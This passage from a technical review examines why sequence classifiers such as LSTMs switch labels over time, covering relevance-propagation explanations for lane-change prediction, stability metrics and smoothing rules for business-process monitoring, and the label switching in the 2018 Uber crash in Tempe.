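These scores are little help in judging how often a label flickers, because the tests treat each case as a separate moment. Both studies also left out difficult sequences. Shi and colleagues removed vehicles that changed lanes in both directions within the prediction horizon, and De Cristofaro and colleagues discarded lane-change segments that contained another lane change. *DNC-IMM* (2026), which combines a motion-tracking filter with a neural network, plots probabilities through time. In its examples, the probability of "keep" falls and that of the correct direction passes 0.5 before the car crosses the line, but there are too few examples to tell how often the label switches back.

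### A live system on a German motorway

Wehner, Powlesland and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Online Lane Change Predictions on a Digital Twin*, built a system that predicts lane changes in live traffic and explains each prediction. Its data come from Providentia++, a continuously updated computer model of a stretch of motorway between Munich and its airport. Roadside cameras supply the position of every vehicle.

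For each prediction, an LSTM reads four frames, half a second apart. Each frame describes the car and six of its neighbours with seven numbers per vehicle: two for position, two for velocity, one for heading, and the number of lanes to the left and to the right. This gives 49 numbers per frame and 196 in all. The network then predicts whether the car will move left, move right or stay in its lane during the next 2.5 seconds. Since it reads only these four frames, its label can switch because an old frame has dropped out, just as the hospital models' labels can switch when old data leave their 48-hour window.

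The design comes from Patel and colleagues, and Wehner and colleagues refer readers to that study for the network's performance. On real motorway traffic, a single LSTM in that study averaged 37.6% with the three classes weighted equally, only slightly above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Patel and colleagues had trained it on equal numbers of each class, and in ordinary traffic fewer than one in 100 of its "left" predictions were right. The Munich network learned from different data and may be much better, but Wehner and colleagues give no overall accuracy for it, so the predictions being explained may be wrong even if the explanations are faithful.

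### Passing relevance back through the network

The explanations come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts with the score of one class and passes it back through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer until it reaches the original 196 numbers. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) sets out rules for each kind of calculation in an LSTM.

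Where the network computes a weighted sum, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added:

$$R_j = \sum_s \frac{a_j w_{js}}{\epsilon_s + \sum_i a_i w_{is}}\,R_s.$$

Here $a_j$ is the value of input $j$, $w_{js}$ is its weight in sum $s$, and $R_s$ is the relevance assigned to that sum. The small number $\epsilon_s$ has the same sign as the sum and prevents division by a number close to zero, but it also absorbs a little relevance. The bias counts as another input, but its share of the relevance is not propagated further back.

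An LSTM also multiplies signals by gates. For these products, Arras and colleagues recommend giving everything to the signal:

$$R_{\text{gate}} = 0, \qquad R_{\text{signal}} = R_{\text{product}}.$$

They assign nothing to the gate because it controls how much information passes but is not meant to carry information itself. They also give a mathematical argument. A sigmoid gate never reaches zero, so the product $\sigma(z_g)\tanh(z_s)$ is zero only when the signal $z_s$ is zero. The nearest point where this happens differs from the real case only in the signal, so a linear approximation around that point assigns nothing to the gate.

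*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) explains that functions such as tanh pass their relevance on unchanged. At the cell state, relevance splits between the old memory and the new candidate in proportion to their contributions. Each step further back multiplies the share by another forget gate's value, much as in REAT, the decomposition method tested on film reviews.

### One step with numbers

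This example uses an LSTM with a single memory cell that collects evidence for "left", and leaves out layer normalisation for now. The forget gate of 0.90 reduces the old cell state from 0.80 to 0.72. The input gate of 0.50 reduces the new candidate from 0.56 to 0.28. Adding the two results gives a new cell state of 1.00.

The tanh of the cell state is 0.762. An output gate of 0.75 reduces this to 0.571, and an output weight of 3.5 turns it into a score of 2.00 for "left". LRP passes all 2.00 back to the cell state, because it assigns no relevance to the output gate and passes relevance through the tanh unchanged. It then splits the 2.00 in the ratio 0.72 to 0.28, so the old memory receives 1.44 and the new candidate 0.56.

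The candidate is the tanh of 0.63, a sum to which sideways speed contributed 0.50, heading 0.20 and the bias −0.07. Dividing 0.56 in these proportions gives 0.44 to sideways speed, 0.18 to heading and −0.06 to the bias. The 1.44 goes back to the previous frame, where the same rules divide it.

### What the gate rule misses

Arras and colleagues tested the rule on LSTMs with one memory cell that had learned to subtract one number in a sequence from another. Across 50 trained networks, it correctly gave the number being subtracted negative relevance, in proportion to its size. Occlusion put only about 25% of its relevance on the two numbers that mattered. On film reviews, LRP with this rule was about as good as occlusion at finding the words that supported the correct class, while rules that gave gates a share of the relevance did hardly better than chance. But the rule did worse on the arithmetic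 tasks in networks with more cells, possibly because their gates had begun to store information too.

The danger is clearer in another of their experiments, a simple game in which coins earn a reward only after the player has picked up a money bag. A modified LSTM learned to predict the reward by using the bag to open the input gate for later coins. LRP assigned relevance to the coins and none to the bag, even though the coins would have earned nothing without it. Rules that let relevance flow into the gates did detect the bag.

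A free gap in the next lane could play the same role as the bag. If the gap opens a gate that lets the car's sideways drift count as evidence, LRP will attribute the prediction to the drift alone. An engineer can check for this by closing the gap in the input and rerunning the network.

### The trouble with layer normalisation

The Munich network adds a step that the rules for ordinary LSTMs don't cover. Before applying the sigmoid or tanh, it normalises the $H$ values in a layer:

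$$y_i = \frac{g_i}{\sigma}(z_i - \mu) + b_i.$$

In this formula, $\mu$ is the mean of the values, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $g_i$ and $b_i$ are a gain and a bias that the network learns. Normalisation makes training more stable, but it also makes every output depend on every value in the layer through the mean and the standard deviation.

The simplest solution passes relevance straight through, as though normalisation did nothing. Wehner and colleagues propose a new rule, LRP-Ω, that takes the mean into account:

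$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \left(z_i - \frac{z_i}{H}\right)\frac{g_i}{\sigma}\,\frac{R_j}{z_j},$$

where $z_j$ is the normalised output and $R_j$ its relevance. The subtraction reflects that raising a value also raises the mean, which cancels part of the effect.

Suppose a layer holds the values 3 and 1, with gains of 1 and no biases. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the outputs are 1 and −1. If the first output has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the rule gives the value 3 a relevance of $(3 - 1.5)\times 1 = 1.5$. This total is 0.5 too high because the published formula has no separate term for the effect of one value on another's output. Here, the value 1 lowered the first output by raising the mean, so such a term would give it a relevance of −0.5 and bring the total back to 1.

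The standard deviation causes another difficulty, because doubling both values to 6 and 2 also doubles the standard deviation and leaves the outputs at 1 and −1. A relevance of 1.5 therefore can't be used to predict what would happen if the inputs grew.

### What the evaluation found

Wehner and colleagues tested the explanations on 2,315 cases, with equal numbers from each class. In correctly classified cases, they hid the most relevant groups of inputs one after another and measured accuracy each time. This removal test suits the study of label switches better than most, because accuracy falls only when a label changes.

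Passing relevance straight through normalisation found the most important inputs but ranked the minor ones badly, and after nine removals it did worse than removing groups at random. LRP-Ω did clearly better, and integrated gradients was more faithful than either. Wehner and colleagues suggest that this is because normalisation keeps values away from the flat ends of the sigmoid and tanh, where gradients vanish. They still chose LRP because it ran 10.47 times as fast and they judged its faithfulness comparable.

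The paper doesn't report which inputs usually carried relevance before a lane change. The live display shows only the three most relevant groups of inputs for the current prediction, such as the car's own movement or the position of a neighbouring vehicle. The system adds each input's relevance over the four frames, then averages these totals within each group.

Summing relevance over frames and averaging it within groups can both mislead. A relevance of +0.4 in the oldest frame and −0.4 in the newest adds up to zero, which hides a change that might explain a switch. Averaging can reverse the order of the groups, because movement has three inputs per vehicle while position and lane counts together have four. A total of 0.9 for movement becomes 0.30, while a larger total of 1.0 for position and lane counts becomes 0.25. Averaging the ungrouped relevance over many lane changes, separately for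 each half-second before the crossing, would show what the network usually responds to and when.

### From one prediction to the switch

LRP explains the score of one class at one moment, so its explanation of a label switch leaves out the rival class and the previous moment. *XNAP* (2020) applies LRP to an LSTM that predicts the next activity in a business process, and describes setting the relevance of all the other output classes to zero. If the score for "keep" drops sharply because a lorry ahead has slowed down, an explanation of the score for "left" may leave out the lorry.

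In the single-cell example, the score for "left" was 1.74 one step earlier, when the cell state was 0.80 and the output gate was the same. Suppose the score for "keep" fell from 2.30 to 1.80 between the two steps.

| Part of the margin of "left" over "keep" | Before | After | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for "left" from the newest step | – | 0.56 | +0.56 |
| Support for "left" from older steps | 1.74 | 1.44 | −0.30 |
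| Score for "keep" | 2.30 | 1.80 | +0.50 |
| Margin | −0.56 | 0.20 | +0.76 |

The label switches to "left". LRP attributes most of the new "left" score of 2.00 to older steps, although their support has weakened. This analysis does not cover the 0.50 fall in the "keep" score, which accounts for about two-thirds of the change in the margin between the two scores.

An engineer can recover both missing parts by propagating the margin instead of a single score. This means replacing the output weights for "left" with the weights for "left" minus those for "keep". With the network's activations fixed, the LRP rules are linear in the relevance they receive, so the result equals the map for "left" minus the map for "keep". Doing this before and after the switch and subtracting gives

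$$\Delta R_i = \left(R_i^{\text{left}} - R_i^{\text{keep}}\right)_{\text{after}} - \left(R_i^{\text{left}} - R_i^{\text{keep}}\right)_{\text{before}}.$$

If each map sums to its score, the $\Delta R_i$ values, including the biases' shares, sum to the change in margin. The engineer has to match frames by recording time rather than position in the window, as when attributing changes in hospital risk scores.

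The stabilising term needs care here because the margin is close to zero at a switch. Arras and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.001$ for film reviews. With that value and a margin of 0.0005, the weighted-sum rule would lose two thirds of the relevance at the output. Multiplying each hidden value by its difference in weights avoids the division at that layer but does not solve the gate problem. The table's −0.30 comes partly from the forget gate and partly from the flattening of the tanh, and LRP does not identify the input that set the gate. Wehner and colleagues explain only single predictions, so neither calculation has been tested on their network.

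### Twelve votes on one label

Even a good explanation is of little use to a driver if the label changes every fraction of a second. Xing and Xiao (2018), in *Predictions of short-term driving intention using recurrent neural network on sequential data*, reduced the effect of brief errors by voting. They trained LSTMs and GRUs on simulated traffic with five intentions: keeping the lane, changing right, changing left, slowing down and speeding up. The simulator's path planner labelled every step, so the labelled start of each manoeuvre matched the planner's decision exactly.

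The network labelled each of 12 frames, recorded at five frames per second, and the system showed the most common label. In the one example that Xing and Xiao describe in detail, the whole manoeuvre took about 4.5 seconds, and the display switched to "left" about 500 milliseconds after the driver first signalled. The network did not receive the signal light as an input.

That delay is shorter than the vote should allow. If the votes are split only between "keep" and "left", "left" needs seven of the 12, and seven frames span 1.2 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 36 metres in that time. The network may have labelled some frames "left" before the driver signalled, but the paper does not explain the difference.

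It is also unclear how much the vote helped, because the published precision and recall were calculated for individual frames, not for the voted label. On motorway sequences of 12 frames, 92% of the frames the LSTM labelled "left" were correct, and it found 96% of the true "left" frames. Without the car's heading as an input, it found only 85%. This drop is better evidence that heading matters for recognising a lane change than a relevance score would be, though only for simulated cars that all follow the same planner.

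Errors that cluster around a switch are harder to remove by voting across frames than isolated ones. Scheel and colleagues show a sequence in which their network's output closely follows the correct label except when that label changes. They suggest filtering the output over several frames, which would remove brief flickers but could delay a late switch further.

### A car that became a cyclist

A driving system can also change how it classifies an object between two frames. In *On the Road to Clarity*, Roshdi, Petzold and colleagues (2024) studied a driver-assistance model that predicts what a pedestrian will see next, using scenes from the CARLA traffic simulator. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses each image into 50 numbers and can turn such numbers back into an image. An LSTM uses these numbers and the pedestrian's latest action to predict the numbers for the next frame.

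Roshdi and colleagues tested how the LSTM would react to unusual scenes by raising ten of the 50 numbers by 1, 2 or 3. In one scene, this added a car to the decoded image. When they raised the numbers by 2 or 3, the LSTM's predicted next frame showed a cyclist in place of the car. A warning system that relied on this prediction could misjudge the object's speed and path.

They then used LRP to look for the parts of the image that influenced the prediction. The heat maps marked the region of the car, even at a setting where the car was not yet visible. This suggests that the LSTM was responding to the altered numbers in that region. Because the calculation gave all 50 output numbers a starting relevance of 1, the maps describe influence on the predicted frame as a whole and do not explain why it contained a cyclist and not a car.

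Roshdi and colleagues also compared heat maps from a street-crossing scene with maps of human attention and found a moderate correlation of 0.46. The attention maps came from another model, and the paper acknowledges that this model was trained to predict where drivers look, whereas the images showed a pedestrian's view. Even perfect agreement would not show that the heat maps identify what the explained model relied on.

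The altered numbers may also have been unlike any in the LSTM's training data, so the example doesn't show how often real scenes would cause the same mistake. A more direct test would use the decoder's separate outputs for different kinds of object. Propagating the "cyclist" score minus the "car" score back from the affected pixels would identify the numbers that favoured one label over the other. Resetting those numbers to their original values, a few at a time, would then show which ones change the label from "cyclist" back to "car".

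## Business process predictions: measuring and damping unstable labels

Even when a switch can be explained, an organization must still decide whether to act on it. Its computers may record every step of a loan application, a hospital stay or an unpaid fine, and a classifier can update its prediction of the outcome after each record. A brief rise in the predicted risk of default may send a debt to a collection agency too early, and a fraud label that switches back and forth may lead a bank to block and unblock the same customer's credit. *Temporal Stability in Predictive Process Monitoring* (Teinemaa, Dumas and colleagues, 2017) gives these examples and measures how much such predictions change within a single case. In *Stability Metrics for Enhancing the Evaluation of Outcome-Based Business Process Predictive Monitoring*, Kim and Comuzzi (2021) knew of no other study in the field that had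 looked beyond standard performance measures.

### How far a score moves

Let $\hat y_t$ be the score for one of two outcomes after event $t$. For a case with $T$ events, temporal stability is one minus the average change between successive scores:

$$TS = 1 - \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\left|\hat y_t - \hat y_{t-1}\right|.$$

Teinemaa and colleagues average this over cases, so that long cases do not dominate.

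For the scores 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, the absolute changes between consecutive scores add up to 1.3, an average of 0.26, so the temporal stability is 0.74. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the label switches three times, because the alarm starts at the third event, stops at the fourth and starts again at the fifth.

Teinemaa and colleagues measured the size of the changes instead of counting switches because a count depends on the threshold. The sum of the changes equals the number of switches averaged over all thresholds between 0 and 1. Here that average is 1.3, well below the three switches at 0.5, so an office with a fixed threshold should also count the switches at that threshold. *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data* (2025) does this for medical risk scores. It also compares scores only if they lie within ten minutes of each other, whereas temporal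 stability treats two events alike whether they are a minute or a month apart.

The formula counts changes in either direction equally, so a correction lowers stability as much as an error of the same size. Teinemaa and colleagues considered counting only moves away from the true outcome, but a classifier whose score rose from 0 to the correct value of 1 would then rate as more stable than one whose score fell from 1 to 0.99.

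A perfect stability of 1 is not always desirable. If a score starts at 0.5 and correctly ends at 0 or 1, it must change by at least 0.5 in total. The best possible stability is then 0.83 over four events and 0.99 over 40, which makes comparisons between short and long processes misleading.

Stability can also mean that predictions stay the same when a model is retrained. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) defines a decision flip rate as the share of pairs of refitted models that disagree about the same person. A low rate would not rule out label switches partway through a sequence, since the refitted models could agree at every step and still all switch their labels at the same event.

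### How steady the LSTM was

Teinemaa and colleagues built 12 prediction tasks from six public logs, covering loans, sepsis patients, hospital bills, traffic fines and manufacturing. The tasks had between 220 and 129,615 cases, with median case lengths of 4 to 35 events. They compared an LSTM with six versions of random forests and XGBoost, two methods that combine many decision trees. Some versions took a summary of the events so far as input, others took all the events in order, and others used a separate classifier for each prefix length. They calibrated all the scores first, because a classifier whose scores cluster around 0.5 would otherwise look stable.

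A single XGBoost classifier that read the events in order was the most stable on 11 of the 12 tasks. The XGBoost version with summaries usually came second, followed by either the LSTM or a random forest. Teinemaa and colleagues conclude that XGBoost and LSTMs are the most stable methods, though the LSTM usually ranked third at best. Separate classifiers for each length were the least stable, because a different classifier made the prediction after every new event. An LSTM uses the same parameters at every step, so its label switches can't come from a change of classifier.

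The study shows the LSTM's stability only in plots, but it gives exact figures for the tree methods that take summaries as input. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Task | Random forest: stability | AUC | XGBoost: stability | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan accepted (2012 log) | 0.971 | 0.690 | 0.978 | 0.680 |
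| Loan accepted (2017 log) | 0.959 | 0.834 | 0.976 | 0.834 |
| Fine paid or sent to collection | 0.773 | 0.667 | 0.715 | 0.661 |
| Patient returns within 28 days | 0.988 | 0.611 | 0.999 | 0.512 |

High stability doesn't imply accuracy, because a classifier that gives every patient the same score never changes its label. In the last row, XGBoost's predictions of which sepsis patients would return to the emergency room were almost perfectly stable but barely better than chance. When the team chose the model's settings over five training runs, stability rose to 1.000 and AUC fell to 0.490.

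The low stability for fines is less concerning because half of those cases have four events or fewer, and each event can be decisive. On the 2012 loan tasks, the LSTM was less accurate than the other models early in a case but the most accurate later, after informative events arrived at around steps 12 to 20. Some of its late switches therefore probably corrected earlier errors.

Later studies have used "stable" in other senses. Kratsch, Manderscheid and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Business Process Monitoring*, found that deep networks performed more stably than classical methods when one outcome was much rarer than the other. This finding concerns performance across data sets, not labels within a case. Kim and Comuzzi measured how far scores lie from the threshold, because a label based on a score of 0.51 is easily overturned. By this measure, a score that jumps between 0.1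 and 0.9 counts as stable, even though the label changes with each jump.

### Which part of a case moved the prediction

*Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring* (Sahatova, Oyamada and colleagues, 2026) explains LSTM predictions made after 30 events. Attributions to single events are hard to read in a long case, so the method first divides each case into segments. Each transition between two activities gets a score of $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability that the second activity directly follows the first. A transition with a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 scores 4.6. Cutting the case at a transition removes that transition's score from the total but adds a fixed penalty, so an algorithm that minimises the total cuts mainly at unusual transitions. SHAP then gives each segment a share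 of the prediction, using a typical event as the baseline.

In loan applications, segments in which staff completed and checked the application pushed the LSTM towards "accepted". Repeated offers pushed it towards "cancelled", and the last offer often had the strongest effect. For predicted cancellations, replacing the most important segments, which covered 40% of the events, changed the score by 77% of its value on average. Replacing the most important single events changed it by 83%, so explanations based on segments were slightly less faithful but easier to read.

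Like the lane-change explanations, each of these explains a single prediction, not a switch. The segment boundaries mark changes in the order of activities, not in the LSTM's score. To explain a switch, an engineer could keep the boundaries fixed, subtract one explanation from the next, and check for baseline drift, as with the hospital scores.

### What smoothing costs

Teinemaa and colleagues also tried to steady the scores without retraining anything. Exponential smoothing mixes each new score with the previous smoothed value:

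$$s_t = (1-\alpha)\,\hat y_t + \alpha\, s_{t-1}, \qquad s_1 = \hat y_1.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the six scores from the earlier example become 0.2, 0.25, 0.475, 0.44, 0.62 and 0.76. The label switches once instead of three times, and temporal stability rises from 0.74 to 0.87. But the alarm starts at the fifth event, two events later than before.

Whether losing those two events matters depends on how people would have responded to the first alarm. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* measures warning time separately from the first alarm and from the point when the alarm starts to persist. By the second measure, smoothing loses no warning time here, because the unsmoothed alarm also persists only from the fifth event.

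If the score jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 and stays there, smoothing with $\alpha = 0.8$ gives 0.26, 0.39, 0.49 and 0.57, so the label switches three events late. With $\alpha = 0.9$ it switches six events late, and most traffic-fine cases would be over by then.

The smoother is itself a recurrent network, with a single number as its state and a forget gate of $\alpha$, and it can switch the label at a step where the classifier's output does not change. In the clean jump, the label changes at the fourth reading of 0.9, although the classifier's output has stayed the same since the first. Explaining only the latest output would therefore miss the cause. To include the earlier scores, an engineer using a linear attribution method can combine the attributions of all the scores so far, using the smoother's weights.

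Stronger smoothing always increased stability in the experiments. This was expected, because smoothing that starts from the first score can never increase the total movement. The open questions were how much stability would improve and how much AUC would suffer. AUC usually fell, by an amount that Teinemaa and colleagues plot and describe as slight. On the small logs it hardly changed or even rose, and the LSTM gained accuracy on the manufacturing task and two of the three sepsis tasks. A likely reason is that those scores contained more noise for smoothing to remove. However, AUC averaged over whole cases does not show how late an individual alarm comes.

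### Other rules for acting on a score

Engineers can change the decision rule without changing the scores. Hysteresis sets a higher threshold for raising an alarm than for clearing it, much as a thermostat switches on and off at different temperatures. Another rule raises an alarm only after several high scores in a row, and a third keeps an alarm on for a minimum time. The table applies these rules to two cases that both begin 0.2, 0.3, 0.7. The danger is real only in the first case, and the 0.7 in the second was a fluke.

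| Rule | Alarm if 0.4, 0.8, 0.9 follow | Alarm if 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 follow |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 0.5 | Events 3, 5 and 6 | Event 3 |
| Smoothing with α = 0.5 | Events 5 and 6 | Never |
| Raise above 0.65, clear below 0.35 | Events 3 to 6 | Events 3 to 6 |
| Wait for two scores above 0.5 | Event 6 | Never |
| Hold an alarm for at least three events | Events 3 to 6 | Events 3 to 5 |

Hysteresis raises the true alarm immediately and keeps it on, but it also keeps the false alarm on indefinitely. Waiting avoids the false alarm but delays the true one by three events. The 12-frame vote on simulated lane changes has a similar trade-off.

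Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues (2019), in *Fire Now, Fire Later*, put prices on this choice. Let $U$ be the cost of the bad outcome, $I$ the cost of intervening, $C$ the extra cost of intervening for nothing, and $e$ the share of $U$ that an intervention still prevents. Under their cost model, an alarm now is cheaper than no alarm at all if the probability $p$ of the bad outcome satisfies

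$$p > \frac{I + C}{eU + C}.$$

With $U = 10$, $I = 1$ and $C = 2$, the threshold is 0.30 if an intervention prevents 80% of the damage. If waiting reduces that to 40%, the threshold rises to 0.50. After a delay, an alarm may therefore no longer be worth raising, even if the evidence has become stronger.

They let an optimiser choose both the threshold and the number of consecutive high scores to wait for, from one to seven. The delay sometimes cut costs by 20% or more and almost never raised them. In most settings it made no difference, often because the optimiser chose not to wait. The classifiers were tree methods, and the cases were loans and fines, where waiting for another event is seldom as dangerous as waiting another second to brake a car.

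### A price on changing one's mind

Each alarm in that study is final. Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2021), in *Early and Revocable Time Series Classification*, let the system withdraw a decision for a fee. The total cost is

$$C_{\text{error}}(\text{last decision}) + C_{\text{delay}}(\text{time of last decision}) + \sum C_{\text{change}}.$$

Their rule changes a decision only if the classifier's current label differs from it, changing it later is not expected to cost less, and the expected saving exceeds the added costs.

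In its simplest form, a penalty on changes amounts to hysteresis. Suppose either error carries a penalty of 1, a change carries a penalty of $\beta$, and delay carries none. If $p$ is the probability that an alarm is warranted, keeping a decision of "no alarm" has an expected penalty of $p$, and changing it has an expected penalty of $1 - p + \beta$. Raising the alarm therefore has the lower expected penalty when $p$ exceeds $(1+\beta)/2$, and clearing it does when $p$ falls below $(1-\beta)/2$. Setting $\beta$ to 0.3 gives the thresholds of 0.65 and 0.35 in the table. An office that knows the penalty for a reversal can calculate both thresholds instead of guessing them.

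Achenchabe and colleagues tested the full rule on 34 data sets with XGBoost classifiers. Only 3% of first decisions were worth revoking when the penalty for delay was low, and 8% when it was medium. Allowing revocation still reduced the total penalty significantly over a wide range of settings, but the advantage disappeared when the penalty for a change was more than about a tenth of the penalty for an error. Considering the change penalty when deciding, instead of only applying it afterwards, brought a further significant gain in almost a third of the penalty combinations.

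The cost formula penalizes delay up to the last decision, so a system that raises an alarm early, drops it briefly and raises it again gets no credit for the early warning. The test series in each data set also had the same length, whereas in live monitoring the end of an event is not known in advance. Wu, Der and Keogh argue in *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?* (2021) that unwarranted assumptions affect nearly all early classifiers, and that these classifiers would produce many false positives and false negatives in real use.

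Achenchabe and colleagues illustrate a good reversal with a car travelling at 120 kilometres per hour. Its camera detects a dark shape 300 metres ahead. The probability of an obstacle is only 0.008, but the car brakes because a collision would do so much harm. When the car gets closer, its radar detects nothing and the car releases the brake. Both decisions were right given the evidence at the time. "No obstacle" was the more probable class throughout, so a count of label switches would not have included either change of action.

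### When a switch is evidence of error

Some label sequences are suspicious regardless of the scores. For *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) wrote short programs that check a model's outputs for patterns that should not occur. One program checks a heart rhythm classifier. European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal before a doctor diagnoses atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, so the program flags any change from label A to B and back within 30 seconds.

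Kang and colleagues inspected 50 randomly chosen flags from this check, and the classifier had made an error in every one. The sample is small, but 50 correct flags out of 50 would be unlikely if more than about 6% of all flags were false. The heart classifier was a convolutional network, but the check uses only the labels, so it would work unchanged on an LSTM.

Such checks can catch errors that a confidence threshold would miss. In a separate test on traffic video, they flagged errors with higher confidence scores than 94% of the model's detections. Kang and colleagues also used the flags for training, replacing the odd label out with the most common one nearby. Retraining on 1,000 heart recordings corrected this way raised accuracy from 70.7% to 72.1% without any new labels from doctors.

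A flag means that at least one label is probably wrong, but not necessarily B. The guideline defines what doctors count as a diagnosis, so a real burst of irregular rhythm lasting 20 seconds would also be flagged. A classifier that labels a whole recording A when the patient is in B passes without a flag.

### Steady, or right

The case for stability is strongest when every change of label causes disruption. Teinemaa and colleagues describe a hospital that moves a patient from intensive to standard care and back again because a prediction changed twice. A steadier label would have spared the patient two transfers if their condition had not changed. But if the patient had improved and then relapsed, both switches would have been correct, and damping the second could have been dangerous.

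A fairer measure would therefore compare the switches a classifier makes with the switches it should make. *Trustworthy Visual Predicates for Robust Manipulation Understanding under Degradation* (2026) takes a similar approach to labels that describe how objects relate in manipulation videos. It uses the labels from a clean video as the reference and penalises the labels from a degraded video for every step at which only one of the two sequences switches.

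Even this measure needs to be paired with accuracy, because it can score a label that never changes above one that is right more often. Suppose the reference switches from "off" to "on" at the third of six steps. A label that does the same but returns to "off" for the fourth step alone has two extra switches in five transitions, so it scores 0.6. A label that stays "off" throughout misses only one switch and scores 0.8, although it is wrong at four steps and the other label is wrong at only one.

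Making labels more stable does not have to reduce accuracy. *Beyond the Final Label* (2026) studied astronomical objects whose brightness changes over time. It trained a new model on the brightness measurements and the class probabilities that an existing classifier had given at earlier steps. For all three classifiers tested, the new model changed its label less often and was more accurate overall. The paper's measure of stable classification included an accuracy threshold, so an object did not count as a success just because its label stayed the same.

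## The 2018 Tempe crash: what a changing label did to a driving system

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. It then changed its label for her several times, and after each change it ignored its record of where she had been.

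The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the crash in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and in the more technical *Vehicle Automation Report*. Neither identifies the classifier as a recurrent network, so the case is evidence of what a label switch can do to the rest of a system, but not of a recurrent network failing.

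### From detection to impact

The car, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own sensors and software, was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, or 20 metres per second. Herzberg was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk. The software labelled an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown, then predicted its path and planned the car's movement to avoid it.

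| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, which measures distance with laser light) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
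| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted that the pedestrian would stay out of the car's path. It then planned to steer around her to the right, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and it isn't entirely clear why. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that it could not recognise pedestrians away from crosswalks. One passage of the final report supports this, but another describes a narrower fault, that the software could identify pedestrians but did not account for them crossing in the middle of a block. The *Vehicle Automation Report* also describes how the software could predict a path for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, which implies that the label was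 available there.

### How a new label erased her movement

The software predicted each object's path from its tracking history (its earlier positions) and a goal that depended on its label. It normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of following that lane. It gave no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary. When a label changed, the software stopped using the positions recorded under the old label. That left it with one position, which is not enough to calculate speed or direction.

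By a rough calculation, those positions were enough to predict when Herzberg would reach the car's lane. The lane widths and her position at first detection imply that she was walking at about 1.6 metres per second. By 4.2 seconds before impact, the lidar had followed her for a full second. Extending her movement in a straight line from there would have put her in the car's lane about three seconds later, which is roughly when she reached it. At 4.2 seconds before impact, the car was still about 80 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres, even within Uber's limits on automatic braking.

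Losing the history was only part of the problem. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed at "bicycle", so the software was collecting usable positions again, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. During that time, the car passed the last point at which it could have stopped within its braking limits. The NTSB documents don't explain how the software weighed history against goals, but here the goal seems to have prevailed. Smoothing the label would therefore not have been enough, because a steady "vehicle" or "bicycle" label would have come with the same wrong goal.

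### A second without braking

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The detection triggered what Uber called action suppression, in which the software withheld braking for one second, or until the human operator took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

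According to the NTSB, the operator got no alert when the delay began, although IEEE Spectrum's account implies that she did. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. With 0.2 seconds left, hard braking could not prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

The delay probably made less difference than the late prediction. With jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) limited to 5 m/s³, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. By a rough calculation, braking immediately within those limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph. Under the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

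In such an emergency, Uber's design relied on the operator. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact, looked up about one second before it, and started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. The label was unstable or wrong for most of that time, but the car gave the operator no indication of this.

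Uber had removed two other safeguards. About five months earlier, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

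### What the NTSB blamed

According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

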